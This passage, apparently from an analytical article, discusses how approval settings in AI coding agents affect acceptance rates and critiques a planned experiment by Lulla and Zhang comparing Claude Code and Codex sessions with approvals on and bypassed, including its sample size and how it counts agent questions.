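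A new default could also change an approval rate without changing anyone's judgement. In the study, more experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often, and 6.6 more years of experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate. Less experienced developers were more likely to accept suggestions from Cursor's autocomplete. If the new default moved mostly less experienced developers from autocomplete to the agent, the agent's average acceptance rate would fall even though each developer was as willing to accept its code as before.

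### Switching approvals off without users

A planned experiment changes the permission setting without involving users. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing when Claude Code and Codex use an existing software library and when they write their own code. One of its nine hypotheses is that the agents will stop to ask about libraries more often when approvals are on.

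The protocol has each agent do the same 25 tasks in two programming languages, once with approvals bypassed and once without, for a total of 100 sessions in each condition. If the agents asked about libraries in 10% of sessions with approvals bypassed, this sample would be large enough to detect a rise to 25% in the other condition about four times in five. It could easily miss a smaller difference.

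Every session starts from the same files and instructions, so differences in users or tasks can't explain the result. The experiment can therefore test an assumption in much of the earlier arithmetic, that the agent behaves the same way when the setting changes. If an agent asks fewer questions of its own accord when approvals are off, changing the default lengthens runs by more than removing the approval prompts alone would.

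However, the planned measure would make this hard to see. Lulla and Zhang count both the agent's written questions and confirmation prompts that mention installing a package. With approvals on, Claude Code may show such a prompt simply because its settings require one for the installation command. The hypothesis could then be confirmed even if the model behaved identically in both conditions. Counting the agent's written questions separately from the product's prompts would show whether the model's behavior had changed.
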